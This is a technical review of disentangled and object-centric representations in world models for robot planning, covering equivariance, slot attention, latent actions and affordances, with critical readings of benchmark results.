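A world model can satisfy the laws of a group without having a separate part for each factor. In *World Models as Group Actions*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained video models of a robot's view to satisfy three such laws. Doing nothing should leave the robot where it is, a movement followed by its reverse should bring it back, and two ways of making the same overall movement should end in the same place.

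The researchers made artificial action sequences from existing data, without new recordings, by setting all actions to zero, appending the reversed sequence, or dividing the total movement differently among the steps. The training loss penalised differences between final codes that should match under the laws.

They added this loss to two existing models, NWM and DIAMOND, and estimated the robot's movement from the videos the models generated for RECON, a navigation data set. The average violation of the three laws fell from 1.73 to 1.50 for NWM and from 1.99 to 1.76 for DIAMOND. Repeated predictions from the same start and actions also differed less from each other. For NWM, the difference after 64 frames fell from 1.52 to 1.28.

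These are modest improvements on measures very close to the training loss, and the main experiments did not test planning. The laws hold only approximately in practice. Driving a metre, turning left and driving another metre ends at a different spot from a smooth curve with the same total distance and turn, but the method treats the two as equivalent. The error should be slight over a few small steps. The laws also fail when the robot drives into a wall, as they did in the walled grid.

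*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) builds the symmetry into the network instead. Whatever the weights, rotating both the scene and the action rotates the predicted code. If the world has the same symmetry, the prediction error must be equal at every orientation, even if training covered only some.

An ordinary network trained on a limited range of orientations had errors about 13 times larger at the worst unseen orientation in a two-dimensional test, and 17 times larger in a three-dimensional one. Training it on rotated copies of the data reduced these factors to between 1.06 and 1.46, which provided most of the benefit that the equivariant architecture guaranteed. Although the equivariant model's error was equal across orientations, it was not low in three dimensions, where its squared error was still 43% of the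 error from predicting no change.

In a simulated task of pushing a block to a given pose, the equivariant model controlled the block's angle equally well at familiar and unfamiliar orientations, while the ordinary model's error was 9.6 degrees larger at unfamiliar ones. The equivariant model needed a planner that also respected the symmetry to achieve this.

Both papers support the equivariance condition of the symmetry definition. However, neither requires the representation to encode factors such as position and orientation in separate parts, so their gains are not evidence for disentanglement.

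### Separating the agent's effects from the world's own changes

*DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits each change into what would have happened anyway and what the action added. If an agent pushes a block on a slope, gravity causes part of the movement and the push causes the rest. Like ACF, *DWM* compares acting with not acting, but it separates two causes of change instead of the factors of a state.

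One method starts from LeWM, a world model that learns to predict the next code from pixels, and adds a second output called the world head. During training, the world head sees the same history with different actions. One penalty pushes its output to be the same for all these actions but different for different histories. Another pushes the rest of the prediction to be at right angles to the world head's output.

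To choose actions, the agent used the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and samples again near them. The researchers added gravity or drift to three standard tasks and compared success rates, including two other disentangling penalties, PLSM and NCL:

| Task | Change the agent does not cause | LeWM | PLSM | NCL | DWM |
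|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into place | Gravity makes the block slide | 32.0% | 32.7% | 34.0% | 44.0% |
| Move an arm to a pose | Gravity pulls on the arm | 60.0% | 60.0% | 58.7% | 70.7% |
| Reach a target in two rooms | The agent drifts | 60.0% | 64.0% | 66.0% | 76.7% |

The method made no clear difference on the versions without gravity or drift, which fits its purpose. Adding the same objective to another world model, DINO-WM, raised success on the altered tasks by 10.2 points on average. Extra data did not substitute for the objective, as LeWM succeeded only 30% of the time on the sliding block when the agent did nothing in 30% of the training frames.

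Each figure in the table comes from 50 start-goal pairs and three planner runs. The runs used different planner seeds, so they do not measure how much the result varies across training runs of the model.

It is also unclear whether the world head learned how the world changes when the agent does nothing. The tests confirm that its output hardly changes with the action, but neither penalty compares that output with what actually happens when the agent does nothing. Some other description of the current state could also be unaffected by the action and differ between histories.

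The agent discards the world head after training and plans with the whole prediction, so the planner never uses the separated parts. On the sliding block, the one-step prediction error fell by 90%. The most direct explanation for the better planning is that the extra training objective made the predictions more accurate by encouraging separation.

In *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe FactorWorld, a planning system with separate parts for the fixed scene, the agent and other moving objects. For training, they combined four paths of the agent with four paths of the other objects in the same scene, giving 16 recordings. The agent's part should stay the same when only the other objects' path changes, and vice versa.

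In MiniGrid, a simple grid world with a moving ball, this worked well. Changing the ball's path originally altered the code, after a simple split, about half as much as changing the agent's path did. In the agent's part of the new code, this ratio fell from 0.51 to 0.13. The researchers then compared success rates for two planners:

| What the planner receives | CEM | FactorWorld's planner |
|---|---|---|
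| The whole code | 13.56% | 78.80% |
| The whole code and the three parts | 19.20% | 82.40% |
| Only the agent's part | 12.67% | 75.33% |

FactorWorld's planner extracts the agent's pose, the goal and the obstacles from the code, then searches for a short path on the resulting map. With the unchanged code, this planner's success rate was about 65 percentage points higher than CEM's. Using the separated parts added another 3.6 points, roughly the size of the variation between runs. This gain may not come entirely from separation, because the system also uses labels to train extra networks that turn the parts into corrections.

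The benefit was smaller still in two driving simulators. In MetaDrive, success was 99.33% with or without the parts, which left almost no room for improvement. In CARLA, adding the parts raised success from 97.56% to 98.00%. With another search method, adding them lowered success in MetaDrive from 78.67% to 47.11%. Shi and colleagues conclude that better separation does not automatically lead to better planning.

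This experiment used more information than an ordinary agent has. It required replays of the same scene with different combinations of movements, as well as labels for positions and motion. A simulator can provide both, but a robot in a kitchen cannot easily repeat a scene while changing only the cat's movements.

### Separated codes for actions

Most videos do not come with a record of actions. A latent action model infers a code for the action from successive frames and learns to predict the later frame from the earlier one and this code. The code can easily include details irrelevant to the action, such as a change of lighting, because they help predict the later frame.

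*DiLA* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates the layout of a scene from its appearance. Its action code has to predict only changes in layout, while another part of the model stores colours and textures. This separation lets the model apply a hand's movement from one video to a robot arm in another.

After further training with real action labels, the model served as a simulator for planning on VP², a set of robot tasks. Its combined score was 41.44, compared with 21.54 for AdaWorld, another latent action model. The gain varied a lot across tasks. For pressing a blue button, the success rate was 78%, compared with AdaWorld's 29%, but for setting a block upright it was 3%, compared with AdaWorld's 5%.

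DiLA and AdaWorld differ in much more than separation, including their video features and prediction networks. The ablations are a fairer comparison, but they measured video prediction, not planning. Removing the appearance pathway increased the prediction error from 0.263 to 0.344, even though the reduced model had 646 million trainable parameters compared with DiLA's 123 million. The separation evidently helped DiLA predict video. The researchers note that DiLA does not separate the movements of several objects and that abstract action codes lose some of the precision needed for fine control.

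In *GDLAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the action code into four groups. Each group has its own limit on how much information it can hold, and penalties encourage the groups to store different information and affect different regions of the image. One group is meant to record slow changes in appearance, and the others have no fixed meaning.

The researchers used these codes to pretrain robot policies that take pictures and written instructions as input. On SIMPLER, a simulated manipulation benchmark, the policies succeeded 66.7% of the time, 9.4 percentage points more than with the strongest earlier code, MVP-LAM. They also reached 94.4% on another benchmark, LIBERO. This is a better comparison than DiLA's because the researchers replaced only the latent action model in the training pipeline.

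The comparison still does not isolate the effect of separation, because GDLAM's codes also contained more information about the true actions than the rival codes did. Removing the penalty that keeps the groups distinct lowered the DCI score from 0.88 to 0.61, but it also lowered the measured action information from 1.22 to 1.14 bits. For these ablations, the paper does not report how well policies trained on the altered codes performed. GDLAM's higher disentanglement scores are also hard to interpret, because the evaluation treated its code as four groups and each rival code as a single block.

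### What a planner can do with separate parts

Some planners cannot benefit from a code that gives each factor its own dimension. LeWM's planner scores a predicted state by its squared distance from the goal in code space, and rotating the whole code leaves these distances unchanged. If the predictions were equally accurate, the planner would therefore choose the same actions with a rotated code, even one that scored near zero on DCI disentanglement. Separating the factors could still help the world model by making the predictions easier to learn.

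A planner can benefit directly from a disentangled representation if it uses the parts differently, for example by ignoring a moving ball. FactorWorld tested a version of this and found that using only the agent's part did not help either planner in MiniGrid. That part may have left out useful information about the scene, so the result does not rule out a benefit elsewhere.

The strongest theoretical case for disentanglement in control still comes from factored decision processes. Testing it would require giving learned factors, such as ACF's, to an algorithm that exploits their sparse dependencies, then repeating the experiment with the same factors mixed by an invertible matrix and comparing reward and learning speed.

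## Objects and what can be done with them

The grid world contains a single object, so any colour a code stores must belong to that object. Suppose a picture shows a red cube beside a blue ball. A code that lists the colours and shapes in the picture contains red, blue, cube and ball, and a blue cube beside a red ball produces the same list. The code separates colour from shape, but a robot sent to fetch a red cube could not use it to tell whether the picture contains one. Researchers call this the binding problem, because the code has to bind each colour to the right shape.

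A longer list with separate numbers for each object, such as (colour 1, shape 1, colour 2, shape 2), records which colour goes with which shape. But the objects then share no features, even for properties they all have, as Majellaro, Collu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning*. A network that has learned to read colour from the first number has to learn it again for the third number, and the list has no room for a third object. The usual solution is to divide the code into object slots, which are vectors of equal length that all store properties in the same format.

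### How slot attention assigns a picture to slots

The best-known method comes from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each of which describes a small region and its location. Slot attention then distributes these regions among K slots:

1. Fill each slot with random numbers, using the same bell curve for all slots.
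2. Score how well each slot matches each region, using the dot product of learned linear versions of the two vectors.
3. For each region, convert its scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots.
4. Average the regions for each slot, weighted by the slot's shares, and use the result to update the slot.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The researchers used three rounds.

Suppose a region scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B. The shares are proportional to e² and e⁰, so A gets 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 of the region and B gets 0.12. The update makes A more like that region. If A's score then rises to 4 and B's stays at 0, A's share rises to 0.98. Because the shares add up to 1, a slot can gain part of a region only if another slot loses it. Small random differences at the start therefore grow into a clear division.

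During training, a decoder draws each slot separately, with a mask that determines which pixels the slot accounts for, and combines the results into one picture. The model learns only from the reconstruction error, without object labels. On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with a few simple solids, the masks matched the true objects with a score of 98.8, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Replacing slot attention with an ordinary network lowered the score to 60.4. On pictures with several dSprites shapes, the score was 91.3 with slot attention and 60.3 with the ordinary network.

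Slot attention has since become a standard method. DINOSAUR, a successor to slot attention, copes better with real photographs by reconstructing the features of a pretrained network instead of pixels, according to *QASA* (2026). *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes how another successor, SAVi, keeps slots consistent between video frames by also predicting how each pixel moves. However, in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025), Tian, Yang and colleagues found that existing slot methods were still too sensitive to low-level features and captured outlines and shapes poorly.

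### Swapping two objects

The symmetry definition of Higgins and colleagues does not fit interchangeable objects well. Suppose a row of five columns, numbered 0 to 4, wraps around, with ball A in column 1 and ball B in column 3. Moves of A commute with moves of B, so the code (a, b), which has one part per ball, is disentangled.

A transformation that swaps the balls' positions does not commute with the moves of either ball. Moving A one step right and then swapping leaves A in column 3 and B in column 2, whereas swapping first and then moving A leaves A in column 4 and B in column 1. The swap also changes both parts of the code at once. A decomposition with one part per ball therefore cannot include it.

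The enlarged group still splits, but in an unhelpful way. For balls at positions a and b, one such split gives the code (a + b, a − b), with both numbers wrapping around at 5. Moving both balls right changes only the first number. Moving them in opposite directions changes only the second, and so does swapping them, which reverses its sign. This code is disentangled, but neither number alone gives the position of either ball.

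If the balls look different, one can leave the swap out of the group. If they look the same, the encoder cannot identify which is A. It could list the left ball first every time, which gives (1, 3) when the balls are in columns 1 and 3. But if the ball in column 1 then moves three steps right, the code becomes (3, 4), and both numbers change even though only one ball moved.

Slot attention avoids this problem by not giving the slots a fixed order. Locatello and colleagues prove that rearranging the starting slots rearranges the final slots in the same way and changes nothing else. Seven slots have 7! = 5,040 possible orders, all of which describe the same scene, so the code is a set. Any model that uses the code should produce the same output for every order, for example by applying the same small network to each slot and adding up the results. Disentanglement then applies within each slot,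 where colour, shape and position can still have separate parts.

Slot attention alone does not clearly separate an object's properties, such as its texture and shape. Majellaro and colleagues built a version, DISA, whose slots have four parts with roles fixed in advance: texture, shape, position and scale. One encoder receives a filtered picture that shows mostly edges, and only its output determines the objects' masks, so it has to capture shape. A second encoder receives the full picture and supplies the texture. On three synthetic data sets, DISA found objects about as well as earlier methods or better, and in most cases it separated texture from shape. For example, it could generate an image of one object with another's texture.

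### What an affordance is

A robot also needs to know what it can do with an object. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term "affordance" in 1977 for the actions that an environment makes possible for an agent. An affordance depends on the agent's body as well as the object. Anything of the right height and firmness affords sitting, whatever its colour, while water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. Zhong, Ogata and colleagues (2019) remark in *Disentanglement in conceptual space during sensorimotor interaction* that a robot with one simple gripper cannot make use of what a piano affords.

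Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, gave a formal definition for Markov decision processes. Each action a has an intent, I_a(s), which is the distribution of next states that the action should bring about from state s. The pair (s, a) is an affordance if

d( I_a(s), P(·|s, a) ) ≤ ε.

Here P(·|s, a) is the actual distribution of next states, ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1, and d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

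Suppose the intent of "open" is that the door ends up open, and an unlocked door sticks one time in ten. The distance is ½(|1 − 0.9| + |0 − 0.1|) = 0.1. For a locked door, it is ½(1 + 1) = 1. With ε = 0.2, only the unlocked door affords opening. Whether opening the door is a good idea doesn't matter. In the paper's example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent about to go to bed.

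This definition describes the agent by its actions and their effects, and treats the object as just part of the state. It does not require a representation with slots or separate properties. The definition is meant to make planning and learning easier by ruling out hopeless actions. In a 19-by-19 grid with unreliable actions, an intermediate number of affordances gave the best plans when data were scarce. With too many, the agent had too much to estimate from the available data, and with too few it lost useful actions.

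### A door

A door with three factors shows what a disentangled code can add. The factors are its distance p from a robot (0 to 3 steps), its colour c (0 for red, 1 for green, 2 for blue) and its lock state l (0 for unlocked, 1 for locked), so the door has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. The robot can open the door when it is unlocked and at distance 0 or 1, whatever its colour, which gives 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 states.

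| Door | Separated code (p, c, l) | Mixed code (p + c, c + l, p + l) | Can the robot open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, unlocked, one step away | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | yes |
| The same, painted blue | (1, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | yes |
| The same as the first, locked | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | no |
| The same as the first, three steps away | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 3) | no |

In the separated code, p and l determine the answer and c is irrelevant, so a readout that ignores colour has to learn only eight cases instead of 24. In the mixed code, as in the grid world, recovering even one property, such as the lock state, requires all three numbers.

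The separated code also makes it easy to imagine changes. If the door won't open, a planner can set l to 0, leave the other values alone and check whether the door would then open. If it would, a key is worth looking for. When opening fails at (3, 0, 0), changing l makes no difference but changing p does, so the robot should move closer.

Slots can let a model apply this knowledge to other objects. If every slot stores the lock state in the same place, a readout that learned from doors that locked things don't open can apply this to a chest, even if its training data contained no chests. The same is true of weight and whether an object can be lifted. But the encoder must represent the property the same way for the new object, and the results on unseen combinations show that encoders often don't.

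An affordance depends on the robot as well as the object, so the object's code does not contain it. A robot with a longer arm could open the door at distance 3, although the door and its code would be the same. An encoder also cannot extract properties that a picture does not show. A locked door usually looks like an unlocked one, and a full box like an empty one, so the robot may have to try the handle or lift the box first. Even with a perfectly separated code, the readout could learn that red doors don't open if all the locked doors in training were red.

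### Why a locked door does not fit the symmetry definition

In a group, every transformation must be possible in every state and have an inverse. The action "open" does nothing to a locked door, and if it opens doors but never closes them, it has no inverse either, like the blocked step in the walled grid.

A reversible handle removes the second difficulty. Suppose we add a fourth number, o, which is 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is closed. When the door is within reach, turning the handle switches o if the door is unlocked and does nothing if it is locked, and turning the key always switches l. Repeating either action undoes it, so the two actions generate a group. But their order matters, because if the door starts closed and unlocked, turning the handle and then the key leaves it open, while turning the key first leaves it closed.

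Under this definition, the effect of an action on one part of a disentangled code can never depend on another part. The handle's effect on o depends on l, so o and l must share a part. This effect also depends on whether the robot can reach the door, so p must be in that part too. Only colour, the one property that has nothing to do with opening the door, can have a separate part.

The same conflict arises whenever one property determines whether an action can change another, as is typical with affordances. This conflict affects only the symmetry definition. The code (p, c, l, o) is still modular and explicit, and a factored decision process can represent the door by making p and l parents of o.

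### Local symmetries

Groupoids describe reversible transformations without requiring each one to apply everywhere. A groupoid is a set of points with reversible arrows between them, and two arrows combine only if the second starts where the first ends. In *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón, 2026), the points are states. An arrow may join two states only if their available actions, the results of those actions and the rewards all correspond. For example, an arrow can join an unlocked red door to an unlocked blue one if colour affects nothing else, but not to a locked door, because "open" has a different effect there.

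States connected by arrows form an orbit, and the agent stores what it learns only once for each orbit. The paper's example is a city with many similar crossings. After learning to turn left at one crossing, the agent can reuse what it learned at another, even one with a different orientation, because the arrow between them also translates the directions.

Opperman and colleagues tested this in grids with obstacles and slow terrain, where the agent saw only the three-by-three block of cells around it. The agent treated two positions as equivalent if the block around one was a rotation or reflection of the block around the other. In a grid of 200 by 200 cells, it grouped the 40,000 states into about 1,350 orbits, or about 30 states per orbit. In large, cluttered grids, it learned more slowly than standard Q-learning at first and then overtook it.

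In sparse grids the method generalised too much. Most blocks there are empty and therefore identical, so the agent stores a single preferred direction for places on different sides of the goal. The formal definition does not prevent this, because it too compares only the immediate results and rewards of each action, and an ordinary step has the same reward on every side of the goal. The experiments also did not compare the method with a disentangled code. A groupoid can represent how locked and unlocked doors behave differently, but the agent still has to detect which doors are locked.

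### Object codes in agents

The earliest strong result for agents with object slots came from *COBRA* (Watters, Matthey and colleagues, 2019), an agent tested on coloured shapes that it could click and push around a screen. COBRA first explored without rewards, learning to divide the picture into slots and to predict how each slot changes after a click. For each task it then learned only to predict the reward, and chose the action with the best predicted result one step ahead.

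COBRA solved most tasks with 100 to 1,000 rewarded steps, while the comparison agents needed between one million and 100 million. After learning to sort objects by colour with all but one pair of colours, it could also sort the missing pair. One comparison agent used the same slots and the same method of choosing clicks but had no model for planning. It needed at least a million steps, so slots alone were evidently not enough to make COBRA this efficient. The tasks were also favourable, since objects never collided and each action moved at most one of them.

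Object codes can also support conditional rules. In *Object-centric proto-symbolic behavioural reasoning from pixels*, van Bergen, Hübotter and Lanillos (2024) trained an agent from pixels to push squares left if the scene contained a heart and right otherwise. The same small network sets a goal for every slot, using an average over all slots as context. They report that leading algorithms without object codes could not solve this task. Again, the work did not cover collisions.

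Two world models from November 2025 deal with objects that touch. FIOC-WM, from *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025), divides each slot into constant properties, such as colour and shape, and changing ones, such as position and speed. It also learns which objects affect each other at each moment, and one part of the agent chooses which interaction to cause next. The table gives success rates on new combinations of object properties. EIT also uses object codes, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 use a single code for the whole scene.

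| Tasks | FIOC-WM | EIT | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes and switches | 91% | 92% | 90% | 95% |
| Household tasks (i-Gibson) | 79% | 70% | 62% | 65% |
| Household and tabletop tasks (Libero) | 76% | 73% | 59% | 69% |

FIOC-WM did best on the two household benchmarks, although its lead over EIT on Libero is small compared with the variation between runs. TD-MPC2, which has no object slots, did best on the simplest tasks.

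In ablations on Libero, removing the division into constant and changing properties lowered success on new combinations from 70% to 64%. Treating all objects as interacting all the time lowered it to 52%, and removing the level that chooses interactions lowered it to 42%. Separating properties within objects helped, but much less than modelling how objects interact.

Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, expected that separating each object's properties would help a robot arm lift objects in new combinations of shape and colour. Their model, DLPWM, uses separate numbers to represent each object's position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. It reconstructed pictures better than DreamerV3 in most comparisons, including pictures of unseen combinations, and predicted about equally well. But agents trained on these numbers did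 worse than DreamerV3 at lifting a cube. They learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp it.

Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm touched an object. The code for the object began to change up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was close but had not yet moved anything. The separation therefore failed when the robot most needed information about the object's position. They suspect that this drift caused the poor grasping, but they did not test this by correcting the drift, and they trained each model only twice.

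A different division worked better for a robot that had to pick up one cube among many. Emukpere, Deffayet and colleagues (2025), in *DOCIR*, split the camera picture by role into the robot, the target and everything else. They compared this with a separate image for each object and with the undivided picture, both of which came with a learned label for the target. The target changed from episode to episode:

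| Objects on the table | Split by role | One image per object | Undivided picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 56% | 15% |
| 5 | 95% | 49% | 0% |
| 7 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 94% | 3% | 0% |

On a real arm with five objects, the role-based agent succeeded in 80% of 30 attempts. The gain came from separating the target from the obstacles, and giving the robot its own image made little difference. A cube's role depends on the episode, since the same cube is the target in one and an obstacle in the next. Someone also has to tell the system which object is the target, and the role-based code represents this information much more conveniently than the other codes do. The experiment shows that it is useful to divide a code to suit the task, which is different from finding the factors of the world.

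### Learning affordances directly

An agent may not need to represent an object's properties if it can learn from experience which actions work. Khetarpal and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether a movement would succeed in a room divided by a wall, and a second network to predict the result of movements the first predicted would succeed. For a movement longer than any in training, all five runs of this method gave sensible predictions, while only one of five ordinary models did. But the network received the agent's true coordinates, which are already a disentangled representation.

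A4D, which Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) present in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, starts from photographs. It uses the shared code of CLIP for images and text, and draws a line from the code for the opposite of an affordance, such as "not movable", to the code for "movable". Let z be the image's code, n and m the codes of the two phrases, and u = m − n. The position of the image along the line is

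λ = (z − n)·u / |u|²,

which is 0 at "not movable" and 1 at "movable". A4D counts the object as movable if λ is above ½. With n = (0, 0), m = (2, 0) and z = (1.4, 3), λ is 2.8/4 = 0.7, so the answer is yes. The 3 has no effect on the result, so differences in appearance at right angles to the line do not matter. Further training on labelled photographs moves the images towards the correct end.

| Test | A4D | GPT-5.4 |
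|---|---|---|
| Familiar affordances, familiar kinds of object | 94% | 79% |
| Familiar affordances, new kinds of object | 86% | 79% |
| New affordances, familiar kinds of object | 61% | 85% |
| New affordances, new kinds of object | 61% | 83% |

A4D takes 22 milliseconds per judgement, while GPT-5.4, a general model OpenAI has since superseded, takes about 2.6 seconds. What A4D had learned about an affordance carried over well to new objects, without any explicit representation of weight or shape. New affordances were much harder, but in a separate test, 16 labelled examples raised accuracy on a new affordance from about 70% to over 92%.

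The affordances in A4D are not independent. Each has its own line, but they all share an encoder, and retraining it for one affordance also moves images along the lines for the others. When Siva and colleagues added new affordances in three rounds using all the available examples, accuracy on the original ones fell from 98.5% to 57.9%. With only five examples per round, it fell by 13.8 percentage points.

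A4D also leaves out much of what makes an affordance a relation. It predicts from a cropped photograph whether an object is openable, as doors generally are, but it cannot detect whether a particular door is locked. The instructions for its automatic labelling mention both a walking robot without an arm and an arm with a gripper, although the label "graspable" should differ between the two. The lines stay fixed after training, so a failed attempt to open the door does not correct them.

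Affordances therefore do not require disentangled properties. For a fixed robot with a short list of actions, it is simpler to learn affordances directly, and adding a new one takes only 16 examples. Separate properties should matter more when the robot has to change the situation. If a code represents the lock separately, a planner can work out that a key would help, which it could not do from a classifier's output of "not openable" alone. None of these experiments tested that advantage by giving the same planner both kinds of code.
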